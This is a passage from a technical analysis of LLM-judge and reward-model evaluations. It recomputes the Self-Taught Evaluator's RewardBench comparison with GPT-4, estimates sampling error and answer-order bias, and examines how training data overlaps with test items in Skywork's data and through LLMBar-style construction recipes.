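The "Zero" in TIR-Judge-Zero means that this version of the judge didn't learn from a stronger model's example judgments, whereas another version learned from those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xu and colleagues conclude that TIR-Judge-Zero learned to use tools "without supervision". This is defensible for the tools, since nobody gave it example programs to copy. But a verdict that contradicts the label gets no reward, so the human labels directly shape what the judge learns.

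Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) use "self-evolving" in a similar sense in *S2J*. They trained a judge from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without judgments from a more powerful model, though a 32-billion-parameter Qwen wrote some of the answers in its training pairs. The judge solves the problem itself before comparing the two answers, and it earns half its reward for the right verdict and half for its own solution. About 20,000 training pairs include human preferences from HelpSteer3. For prompts with no checkable solution, a separate scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the judge's own answer, and the judge earns the second half of the reward if that score is closer to the better answer's score than to the worse one's.

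Researchers disagree about which judges count as independent of stronger models. One version of RM-R1 was built on a Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Sun and colleagues classify this judge as self-evolving, while Xu and colleagues classify it as relying on a teacher model's judgments.

Sun and colleagues also tested what human labels add by training S2J with and without HelpSteer3. They measured its agreement with human preferences on part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark. The untrained model scored 60.4%. Training on mathematics pairs alone lowered this to 54.7%, adding knowledge questions brought it back to 59.8%, and adding HelpSteer3 raised it to 64.3%. On the part of PPE that tests correctness, the judge improved from 56.7% to 63.1% without HelpSteer3. The 4.5-point gain on preferences from adding HelpSteer3 is only moderate evidence that human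 labels help, because the human data also made the training set larger and the researchers scored at most 512 items from each subset. Still, S2J did not improve on preferences without HelpSteer3, whereas the Self-Taught Evaluator gained 5.5 points on HelpSteer2's validation data without human-labeled pairs. This may be because S2J's synthetic pairs separate correct from incorrect solutions, which is of limited use for predicting which of two acceptable answers people will like more.

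## What "matching GPT-4" amounts to in numbers

The comparison with GPT-4 rests mainly on a table of 13 RewardBench results in the *Self-Taught Evaluators* paper. In 11 rows, the overall score is the mean of the four section scores, within rounding. The exceptions are the seed model and GPT-4, the two models that matter most for judging the result.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall, as printed | Mean of the four sections |
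|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (seed) | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, round 5 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Nvidia's scalar model | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

The half-weighted prior sets account for both exceptions. Lambert and colleagues list prior-set scores of 70.4 for the seed model and 70.9 for GPT-4. Adding these at half weight gives exactly the printed figures:

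$$\frac{97.6 + 58.9 + 69.2 + 78.5 + 0.5 \times 70.4}{4.5} = 75.4 \qquad \frac{95.3 + 74.3 + 87.2 + 86.9 + 0.5 \times 70.9}{4.5} = 84.3$$

On equal terms, the judge's gain over its seed barely changes, from 12.9 points to 12.3, but its lead over GPT-4 shrinks by 40%, from 4.0 points to 2.4. Both corrected figures are recalculated from the paper's section scores and do not appear in the paper. The correction also changes when the judge caught up, because the second-round judge's score of 86.0 is clearly above GPT-4's uncorrected 84.3 but roughly level with its corrected 85.9.

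The mismatch looks like an oversight. Two months earlier, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had already listed four-section scores of 76.0 for the seed and 85.9 for GPT-4.

### Where the points came from

Dividing a section's change by four gives its contribution to the overall score.

| Section | Change from seed | Contribution to the gain | Difference from GPT-4 | Contribution to the lead |
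|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.0 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Chat Hard | +25.3 | +6.3 | +9.9 | +2.5 |
| Safety | +22.3 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +1.1 |
| Reasoning | +2.5 | +0.6 | −5.9 | −1.5 |
| Overall | | +12.3 | | +2.4 |

Chat Hard and Safety accounted for 97% of the gain. Between rounds one and five, Chat Hard alone accounted for 3.8 of the 4.4 points the judge added. The judge's lead over GPT-4 depends entirely on Chat Hard, since the judge averages 89.7 on the other three sections and GPT-4 averages 89.8. The Chat Hard result, and therefore the lead, may be partly due to how the researchers made their training pairs.

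The judge's weak spot is Reasoning, where it scored 81.0, compared with 86.9 for GPT-4 and 90.7 for Nvidia's scalar model. The judge was therefore wrong about 19% of the time, and Nvidia's model about 9%. GPT-4 would have been a better choice for judging mathematics and code in August 2024. The judge's Reasoning score peaked at 83.9 in the third round and then fell, while its Chat Hard score kept rising.

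A later Self-Taught Evaluator, built on Llama 3.1, fixed much of this. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists it at 88.4 in Reasoning and 90.0 overall. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 85.2 in Reasoning without self-taught training, so most of the improvement there probably came from the newer starting model. The evaluator's overall score is 7.8 points above that model's 82.2, with Chat Hard accounting for 3.9 of those points and Safety for 3.3.

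### Sampling error

RewardBench's items are a sample of the comparisons that it might have contained, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a judge gets a share p of n independent items right, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. Combining the sections with RewardBench's weights gives the standard error of the overall score:

$$SE = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{358} + \frac{p_H(1-p_H)}{456} + \frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{740} + \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{447} + \frac{p_K(1-p_K)}{984}\right)}$$

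The subscripts stand for Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, math and code. Wang and colleagues don't report math and code results separately. If the judge got 81.0% on both, the standard error of its score is 0.62 points, and nearly half of the variance comes from Chat Hard. The same formula gives 0.71 points for GPT-4. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.62² + 0.71²), or 0.94 points.

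The next table applies this to the fifth-round judge's main rivals. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance.

| Compared with | Difference | Standard error | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | +12.3 | 1.0 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | +4.7 | 0.9 | yes |
| Judge trained on HelpSteer2, one round | +2.7 | 0.9 | yes |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | +2.4 | 0.9 | probably |
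| Judge trained on HelpSteer2, four rounds | +1.3 | 0.9 | unclear |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.2 | 0.9 | no |
| Nvidia's scalar model | −0.4 | 0.9 | no |

The lead over GPT-4 is about two and a half standard errors, so a 95% interval runs from roughly half a point to four points. The standard errors account only for the choice of test items, not for variation between training runs.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for two refinements, one that reduces the error and one that increases it. The first accounts for pairing. Both judges face the same items and probably fail on many of the same ones, which makes the difference between them more certain than the formula for independent samples implies. If their item scores had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the error of the lead over GPT-4 would fall from 0.94 to 0.67. Calculating the real figure would take both judges'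 verdicts on every item, and the self-taught judge's paper reports only averages.

The other refinement is to account for clustering. RewardBench's 984 code items are 164 problems, each in six programming languages, and a judge that misses a bug in Java may well miss it in Go. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors that account for related items can be over three times the naive ones. The effect here is limited because code makes up only an eighth of the score. Even if the judge always got all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, its standard error would rise only from 0.62 to 0.71, and the standard error of its lead over GPT-4 would rise to about 1.0.

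There may be other, uncounted sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that reported standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true here, the real error of the lead would be between 1.6 and 2.4 points. The lead would then no longer be clear, but the gain over the seed would still be clear by a wide margin.

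Two judges can be said to "match" even when they differ, because a noisy test may not detect the difference. The comparison with Nvidia's scalar model is compatible with the Self-Taught Evaluator being anywhere from 2.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. A stricter method, which *A Calibrated Instrument* uses, is to set in advance the largest difference that counts as equivalence and then show that the true difference lies within that bound. Although the two models' overall scores are close, the Self-Taught Evaluator is 5.3 points better in Chat and 9.7 points worse in Reasoning.

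Reward models trained on human labels have no typical score to match. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on four sets of human annotations. It scored 88.8 with HelpSteer2, 79.1 with Open Assistant, 73.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1 with the original HelpSteer. The Self-Taught Evaluator, trained on synthetic pairs, scored 88.3, roughly tying with the best of these and beating the other three by a wide margin, though it started from the Instruct version of the model. The top models scored higher. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model, also trained on HelpSteer2, scored 92.0 in June 2024, and its 3.7-point lead over the Self-Taught Evaluator is well beyond sampling error. The Self-Taught Evaluator paper's claim to match "top-performing" reward models is fair only for models of about the same size.

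### Answer order

The fifth-round judge scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second, which shows that it favors the second answer. The 85.5 is just below GPT-4's 85.9, although GPT-4 might also have scored differently if the better answer had always come first.

The two scores also limit how often the judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose it always picks the first answer on a share F of the items and always picks the second on a share S. It gets the F items right only when the better answer is first, and the S items right only when the better answer is second, so S − F equals the gap between the two scores, 5.6%. At least 5.6% of its verdicts therefore depend on the order. The share could be as high as 23.4% if the judge is never wrong in both orders. The judge is right in both orders on between 76.6% and 85.5% of the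 items.

Random shuffling hides most of this in the overall score. The scores from Wang and colleagues' five shuffles have a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, well below the sampling error, and averaging the two fixed orders removes this variation entirely. Their GPT-4 figure comes from the leaderboard, which also shuffles the answers, so it probably has a similar error of a few tenths of a point.

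The order of the answers matters more to someone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to choose training data. It hardly affects scalar models, because they score each answer separately. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) swapped the order of the answers on several benchmarks and found that a small LLM judge, Qwen3-8B, changed its verdict on 21.9% of items, while a scalar model of the same size did so on 0.2%.

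### Two tests with human answer keys

MT-Bench has 80 hand-written questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and roleplay. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. The HelpSteer2 validation set has about 534 pairs, 5% of a collection of 10,681.

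| Judge | MT-Bench agreement with people | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 77.8 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| Round 1 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| Round 2 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| Round 3 | 78.9 | 70.8 | 61.1 |
| Round 4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Round 5 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 79.1 | – | – |

Training removed about half of the seed's errors on RewardBench, a sixth on HelpSteer2 and a twentieth on MT-Bench. The whole MT-Bench gain came in the first round, and the fourth-round judge did slightly worse than the seed. The paper correctly describes the trained judge as on par with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, but the seed was already only 1.3 points behind GPT-4. The paper has no GPT-4 result for HelpSteer2.

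Sampling error alone could explain the 1.1-point gain on MT-Bench. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on how many of the votes were ties, which Wang and colleagues left out. The standard error is larger if one allows for several votes on the same question. The HelpSteer2 gain of 5.5 points is a little over two standard errors if one treats the two scores as independent. The steady rise over the first four rounds makes that gain more convincing, and a paired comparison would probably strengthen the evidence too.

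Disagreement between people also limits how far a judge can improve on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues found that two people who both expressed a preference agreed 81% of the time. A judge could do better than that by always siding with the majority. If people disagree only because some pairs are toss-ups, the best possible judge would still get 81%. If every person has the same chance of voting against the majority on every pair, it would get 89%, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.81. The seed therefore had between 3 and 12 points to gain, and training raised its score by one. Noisy labels explain a gain this small only if the ceiling is near the bottom of that range.

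(Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement between people and the GPT-4 of 2023, which seems to contradict the 79.1% for a newer version. They counted only the votes on which GPT-4 gave a clear preference and kept to it when they swapped the answers. Wang and colleagues made their judges choose every time and averaged the two orders, so the doubtful cases stayed in.)

HelpSteer2's labels are less noisy. At least three people rated each answer, and Nvidia dropped pairs on which they still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 across the dataset, so the answer rated more helpful is usually the more correct one. A judge trained on the synthetic pairs learns a similar distinction, since their rejected answers are fluent but wrong for the question. The prompts are similar as well. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come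 from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and the Self-Taught Evaluator trained on prompts from other logged ChatGPT conversations.

The best explanation for the flat MT-Bench result is probably that the benchmark tests little of what the judge learned. The judge improved on RewardBench by getting better at spotting answers to the wrong question and at preferring refusals where they were appropriate. MT-Bench's answers are ordinary attempts at the actual question, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely neglects safety. The judge also didn't improve on RewardBench's Chat section, which likewise consists of ordinary attempts and takes some of its pairs from MT-Bench.

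The results by category loosely fit this explanation. Between the seed and the fifth round, agreement with people rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding and by 2 to 3 points on math, reasoning and the humanities. It fell by 3.7 points on roleplay and 1.6 on writing, where taste matters more. But these differences are weak evidence, because each category has only ten questions and the coding result varied between 75.8% and 82.6% across rounds.

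On HelpSteer2, the judge became more accurate with training but not more consistent. The seed gave different verdicts in the two orders on about 18% of the pairs, and the fifth-round judge did so on about 21%. Unlike on RewardBench, neither position had a clear advantage. Some of these changes were random, because Wang and colleagues sampled the judgments at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output vary from run to run.

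### Which GPT-4, and judges since then

The paper's GPT-4, gpt-4-0125-preview, was a reasonable choice because the next versions weren't better judges on RewardBench's four sections. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.1, and the first GPT-4o, from May, 84.7. The August 2024 GPT-4o scored 86.7, which reduces the Self-Taught Evaluator's lead to 1.6 points, less than two standard errors.

All of these scores used the leaderboard's standard prompt. *RevisEval* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, as a plain judge in a different setup, got 92.0% of items right. The mean of the four sections is 91.1, and RewardBench's weighting of math and code might lower it by a point or so. Even at 90, GPT-4o would be ahead of the August 2024 Self-Taught Evaluator. The version of GPT-4o and the setup evidently affect the score by more than the 2.4 points at issue. The Self-Taught Evaluator had also trained on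 the leaderboard's prompt, whereas GPT-4 had not.

The judge was near the top only briefly. A September 2024 copy of the leaderboard in SkyworkAI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models* lists it at 88.6 and GPT-4 at 86.0. Its section scores match those of the version that takes a majority of 32 votes, except for a small difference in Safety. Five LLM judges already scored higher, two of them with only 8 billion parameters. The highest was SkyworkAI's own 70-billion-parameter model, at 93.3. SkyworkAI trained its judges on a mixture that included human-labeled data and synthetic pairs made in a similar way to the Self-Taught Evaluator's.

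By 2026, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 was easy to match. In October 2026, Nandakishore tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B with a limit of 64 tokens per verdict, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. Qwen3-32B got 86.8% of a large sample of RewardBench's items right, close to GPT-4's 88% on the full set. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, got 97.6%.

Larger models do better on newer tests, but the differences between models are still smaller when people supply the correct answers. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs from RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 got 92.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 93.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro got 92.0%. On HelpSteer3, which uses human preferences, the same three got 76.0%, 79.9% and 78.1%, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters got 72.8%.

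## Overlap between training pairs and test pairs

The Self-Taught Evaluator's lead over GPT-4 comes from Chat Hard, where about half of the rejected answers respond to a different question. The judge's training pairs are much like these. A judge can benefit from this similarity without having seen any test item, so a search for copied items can't show that a test is independent of the training data. Test and training data can overlap in at least four ways.

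| Kind | What training and test share | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Item overlap | The same or nearly the same prompts or answers | Search the training data for matching text, then for paraphrases |
| Shared prompt source | Different prompts from the same collection | Trace where both sets of prompts came from, and score the test items from each source separately |
| Construction overlap | The recipe for making one answer worse | Make the worse answers in another way, in training or in the test, and compare the scores |
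| Learned template | Fixed wording or formatting around the items | Remove or reword the template and score the judge again |

Researchers usually use "contamination" to mean item overlap. Finding overlap requires the training data, but anyone who can run a judge can check whether it has learned a template.

How much an overlap inflates a score depends on which parts of the test pair were in the training data. A judge could memorize the verdict if it trained on the test prompt, both of its answers and the label, but not if it trained on the same prompt with two other answers, though it would still have had practice with the question.

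### Matching prompts in Skywork's data

The best-documented case of item overlap involves Skywork AI, whose LLM judges had overtaken the Self-Taught Evaluator by September 2024. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two scalar reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, on 81,973 preference pairs from public datasets. In October, the models ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard.

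About 73% of the pairs come from Magpie, a method in which a chatbot writes its own prompts. The developer gives the chatbot only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the chatbot continues with something a user might ask. It then writes answers to that prompt. ArmoRM scored five answers for each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

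Nathan Lambert, posting on GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, compared the Skywork prompts with RewardBench's. His script breaks each prompt into every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words (n-grams) and flags a training prompt if it shares even one run with a test prompt. The closest match shared 2,128 runs. A passage of L words contains

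$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1) = 7L-63$$

such runs, so 2,128 is exactly what 313 identical words in a row would produce. That prompt proposes a version of Twenty Questions about the user's personality. Two others, which ask the model to act as a novelist and as a generator of TikTok advertising keywords, shared 350 and 294 runs, equivalent to 59 and 51 identical words. Matches that long aren't coincidences.

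| Part of RewardBench | Items | Items with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Math | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Code | 984 | 297 | 30% |
| Total | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

The code matches probably come from only about 50 problems, since each problem appears in six languages. Many of the shorter matches may be stock phrases from math and coding questions, because the 673 test prompts matched 5,402 training prompts, an average of about eight each.

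Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct wrote. Lambert would never have expected a Magpie dataset to overlap with a test, since nobody gives the model any prompts to copy. He suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model reproduced them. LLMBar, for example, took some of its test prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set. Test prompts can therefore end up in a preference dataset even if its makers never looked at the test.

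Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the rest as version 0.2. The number of matching training prompts fell by 92%, from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%, from 673 to 460. Liu and colleagues consider the remaining matches minor and probably harmless. They also found that Preference 700K, another widely used training set, matched 800 RewardBench prompts.

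They then retrained both models on the cleaned data:

| Model | Data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B | cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B | original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B | cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Both overall scores rose slightly. Liu and colleagues write that every category except Chat improved, but this is true only of the smaller model. The larger one improved in Chat and lost 1.5 points in Chat Hard. Each overall score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the increases could be chance, but the overlap can't have raised the scores by much more than a point. This is probably because only the prompts matched. Llama wrote the Magpie answers and ArmoRM ranked them, so the training data didn't contain RewardBench's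 verdicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflict with RewardBench's. When they removed every pair with a matching prompt from the whole dataset, the results were nearly the same.

Choosing which pairs to keep had a larger effect. After releasing the models, Liu and colleagues filtered the data again by hand and with several language models, then added back 20,000 pairs they had discarded earlier. The scores rose to 95.5 and 96.8, three points above the originals. Liu and colleagues didn't release the higher-scoring models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gains reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

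### Paraphrases and shared sources

N-gram filters compare wording, so they can miss a paraphrased prompt. For example, the prompt "My neighbor wants to repaint her old wooden garden fence before winter, so which type of paint should she buy?" has 20 words. Changing "old" to "worn" and "which" to "what" leaves three runs of six unchanged words, so a filter that looks for seven-word matches finds nothing. In general, k evenly spaced word changes can hide a prompt of up to (k + 1)(n − 1) + k words from a filter that looks for runs of n words. One change can therefore hide a 25-word prompt from a 13-word filter. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, notes that a language model can now paraphrase a prompt with no effort, and that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can also get it past a filter.

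Searching for shorter runs of matching words catches more paraphrases but also flags more phrases that match by coincidence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a 13-word filter on the data for their next series of reward models, and about 23% of the samples it flagged were false alarms. They later searched for runs of 5 to 13 words in both the prompts and the answers and had a language model review the matches, but none of the new ones turned out to be real. Because the model reviewed only matches from the n-gram search, this check would have missed a paraphrase with a change in every run of five words. Finding such paraphrases requires a search by meaning, such as retrieving the training prompts closest to each test prompt and having a person or a model compare them.

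The main text of the *Self-Taught Evaluators* paper doesn't describe any search for overlapping items. Some prompts are likely to match exactly, since people paste popular prompts into ChatGPT and WildChat records them. But Mixtral wrote new answers to every prompt, so the benefit from overlap was probably as small as in the Skywork case.

Shared prompt sources are common and harder to avoid. HelpSteer2's ChatGPT conversations come from ShareGPT, a public collection that LLMBar also used. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased prompts from WildChat, the source of the Self-Taught Evaluator's training prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made sure that the prompts in *RewardBench 2* didn't appear in twenty common chatbot tests, but this check didn't cover the training sets of reward models. A shared source gives a judge practice with similar requests, but it doesn't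 indicate which answer is better.

### Good answers to the wrong question

The recipe for the worse answer can give much more away. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar to test whether judges notice that an attractive answer doesn't do what the user asked. For the Neighbor subset, they took an instruction I from a dataset D and looked for the most similar instruction that was still different enough:

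$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

Here sim is the similarity of two instructions according to a sentence-embedding model, and ε is the cutoff above which they count as too similar. The chosen answer was a response to I from a weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. The rejected answer was the dataset's own answer to I′, written by a person or a stronger model. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote I′ and ChatGPT answered it.

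Zeng and colleagues then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They read the remaining pairs and fixed or removed bad ones. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the finished items, a much higher rate than in earlier sets of human preferences.

Together, Neighbor and GPTInst supply 226 of the 456 items in Chat Hard. These items make up 7.6% of RewardBench but determine 12.4% of the overall score. Some of the 46 Manual items may also overlap with the training pairs, since Zeng and colleagues modeled them on the other subsets.

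Wang and colleagues had Mixtral modify the prompt and answer the modified version, which is almost the method used for LLMBar's GPTInst subset. They mention LLMBar as an earlier use of synthetic data but don't discuss the resemblance. EvalPlanner and J1 were trained largely on pairs of the same kind. The Focus section of RewardBench 2 also follows LLMBar. Each of its 495 items has one answer to the user's prompt and three to altered versions of it.

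In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) openly adapted GPTInst to create training data that would rid judges of biases such as a preference for long or detailed answers. In 3,062 of their 8,504 pairs, the rejected answer is off-topic. The table compares the recipes.

| Pairs | Source of the other question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Selection of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Neighbor | same dataset | LLaMA-7B | dataset's own answer | keeps pairs that fool ChatGPT, then people check them |
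| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | LLaMA-7B or dataset's own answer | ChatGPT | same as Neighbor |
| OffsetBias, off-topic | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 or dataset's own answer | GPT-4 | drops pairs that two judges both get right |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Mixtral | Mixtral | Mixtral | drops a pair only if all 15 judgments contradict the label |

The Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs resemble LLMBar's test pairs less closely than Park and colleagues' pairs do. One model wrote both answers in each pair, so the rejected answer isn't systematically more polished, and the pairs weren't selected for fooling a judge. The remaining similarity is that a good answer to a different question loses.

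### How much the recipe explains

Learning that rule can make a large difference. When Zeng and colleagues asked the 2023 GPT-4 to choose the better output, it got 64.2% right on Neighbor. When they added a short list of rules to the prompt, including one to put honest execution of the instruction first, it got 78.7%. Its score on GPTInst rose from 76.6% to 86.4%, and its scores on the other LLMBar subsets rose by 1 to 5 points. If the January 2024 GPT-4 improved by as much on each subset, it would gain about 7 points in Chat Hard and 1.8 overall, which is most of its 2.4-point deficit against the Self-Taught Evaluator. This estimate is rough because the model and the original prompt were different. GPT-4 could evidently recognize many of these off-topic answers but needed to be told how much being off topic mattered, which the Self-Taught Evaluator had learned from thousands of examples.

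Malik and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence. They trained scalar reward models from the same starting models on two sets of pairs, the Skywork data and the Tulu 3 mix of about 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o had judged. Each figure in the table is from the best of several runs, with the Tulu result to the left of the arrow and the Skywork result to the right.

| Starting model | Focus | Safety | Factuality |
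|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 71.3 → 93.7 | 81.1 → 88.0 | 74.3 → 62.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.3 → 89.3 | 81.3 → 90.4 | 72.6 → 63.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 72.5 → 86.3 | 81.8 → 89.3 | 72.4 → 60.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 76.0 → 83.4 | 78.4 → 83.6 | 69.1 → 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2 → 92.3 | 86.7 → 92.0 | 75.4 → 62.5 |

The Skywork data contains pairs made with the LLMBar recipe, because it includes all 8,504 of Park and colleagues' pairs. The gains of 7 to 22 points in Focus are therefore consistent with an effect of making training and test pairs the same way. The Skywork data also made every model worse at Factuality, so it wasn't uniformly better. But the off-topic pairs are only 3.7% of the Skywork data, and the two datasets differ in almost everything else, so the experiment can't show which pairs caused the gains.

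Park and colleagues' own reward model gives a closer comparison. They started from FsfairX, an existing scalar model, trained a second model on some of FsfairX's data plus their new pairs, and merged the two. FsfairX scores 65.1 in Chat Hard, and the merged model scores 81.8. On the six other benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report in the V2 paper, the average fell from 64.6 to 63.5. Most of the new pairs contain errors rather than off-topic responses, so the recipe can't account for the whole gain. But a reward model can evidently gain almost 17 points in Chat Hard without getting better in general.

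However, judges can improve about as much without training on off-topic pairs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one round of training on HelpSteer2's human-rated answers raised Chat Hard by 11.1 points, while one round on the synthetic pairs raised it by 10.1. After four rounds, the gains were 18.3 and 21.4, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error of 2.7. Park and colleagues found something similar with a smaller Llama. Before they added any off-topic pairs, training on 268,000 pairs from existing preference datasets raised the model's accuracy on Neighbor from 32.1% to 64.2%.

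The recipe also isn't enough by itself. Wang and colleagues trained judges for one round on data from four sources:

| Training data | Rejected answer | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | – | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| WildChat, reasoning | answers a modified prompt | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| WildChat, coding | answers a modified prompt | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
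| GSM8K, school mathematics | has a wrong final result | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF, safety | the one people liked less | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

Training on the coding pairs lowered the Chat Hard score by 3 points, a drop small enough to be chance, while training on the reasoning pairs raised it by almost 12. The benefit of pairs with modified prompts therefore seems to depend on their subject. A judge trained on coding pairs may learn to compare a program with its specification, which is of little use for LLMBar's everyday requests. Modifying prompts to make the pairs may still matter when the prompts are also similar to those in the test.

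The most direct test of the recipe is to keep the prompts and change how the model makes the worse answers. Wang and colleagues' judge still made about 60% of the gain over the seed model when it was trained with deliberately bad answers to the original prompts. The remaining 3.1 points of the gain may be due to the training pairs' resemblance to the test pairs, to harder and more useful training pairs, or to both. They report only the overall score for this experiment. If all 3.1 points came from Chat Hard, the difference there would be about 12 points, which would be strong evidence of construction overlap.

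These results suggest that the recipe can raise Chat Hard scores but that other data can raise them nearly as much. A 3-point advantage in Chat Hard from construction overlap would be enough to explain the synthetic pairs' small overall lead over human labels after four rounds. Explaining the lead over GPT-4 would take an advantage of nearly 10 points, which is less likely to come from the recipe alone. A better prompt for GPT-4 might close most of that gap, though. None of this affects the judge's improvement on HelpSteer2's validation pairs.

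The Self-Taught Evaluator got about 115 more Chat Hard items right than its seed model, and results for each subset would help show why. If it gained much more on Neighbor and GPTInst than on GPTOut and Manual, which are also hard, the most likely explanation would be overlap in how the training and test pairs were constructed. GPTOut and Manual have just 93 items between them, so only a large difference would be convincing.

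### Why mathematics pairs improve Safety

All four data sources raised the Safety score by at least 10 points. HH-RLHF raised it most, as expected, since people chose the less harmful answer in that data. The school mathematics pairs contain no dangerous requests or refusals, but they still raised the score from 69.2 to 79.4. Neither construction overlap nor a shared prompt source can explain that gain.

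Llama's earlier safety training can explain where the standard came from. The judging prompt may partly explain why the seed failed to apply it. Its instruction to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions, taken literally, favors the answer that complies with a harmful request. Practice at judging, even on arithmetic, may have made the model rely less on this literal reading. Alternatively, the seed may have sometimes declined to judge harmful text, and fine-tuning may have taught it to always give a verdict. Counting the seed's missing verdicts would help check this, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

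Under either explanation, anyone who uses the judge benefits from the improvement. But a gain in a section unrelated to the training data doesn't prove that the judge has learned a general skill, because the seed model may have had an easily corrected fault in that section.

The Safety gains in Malik and colleagues' experiment have a simpler explanation, which is another case of construction overlap. Skywork's data includes 6,709 pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. Liu and colleagues marked the refusal as better for harmful prompts and compliance as better for harmless ones. The Safety sections of RewardBench and RewardBench 2 also consist largely of choices between refusing and complying.

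### A formatting instruction in JudgeBench

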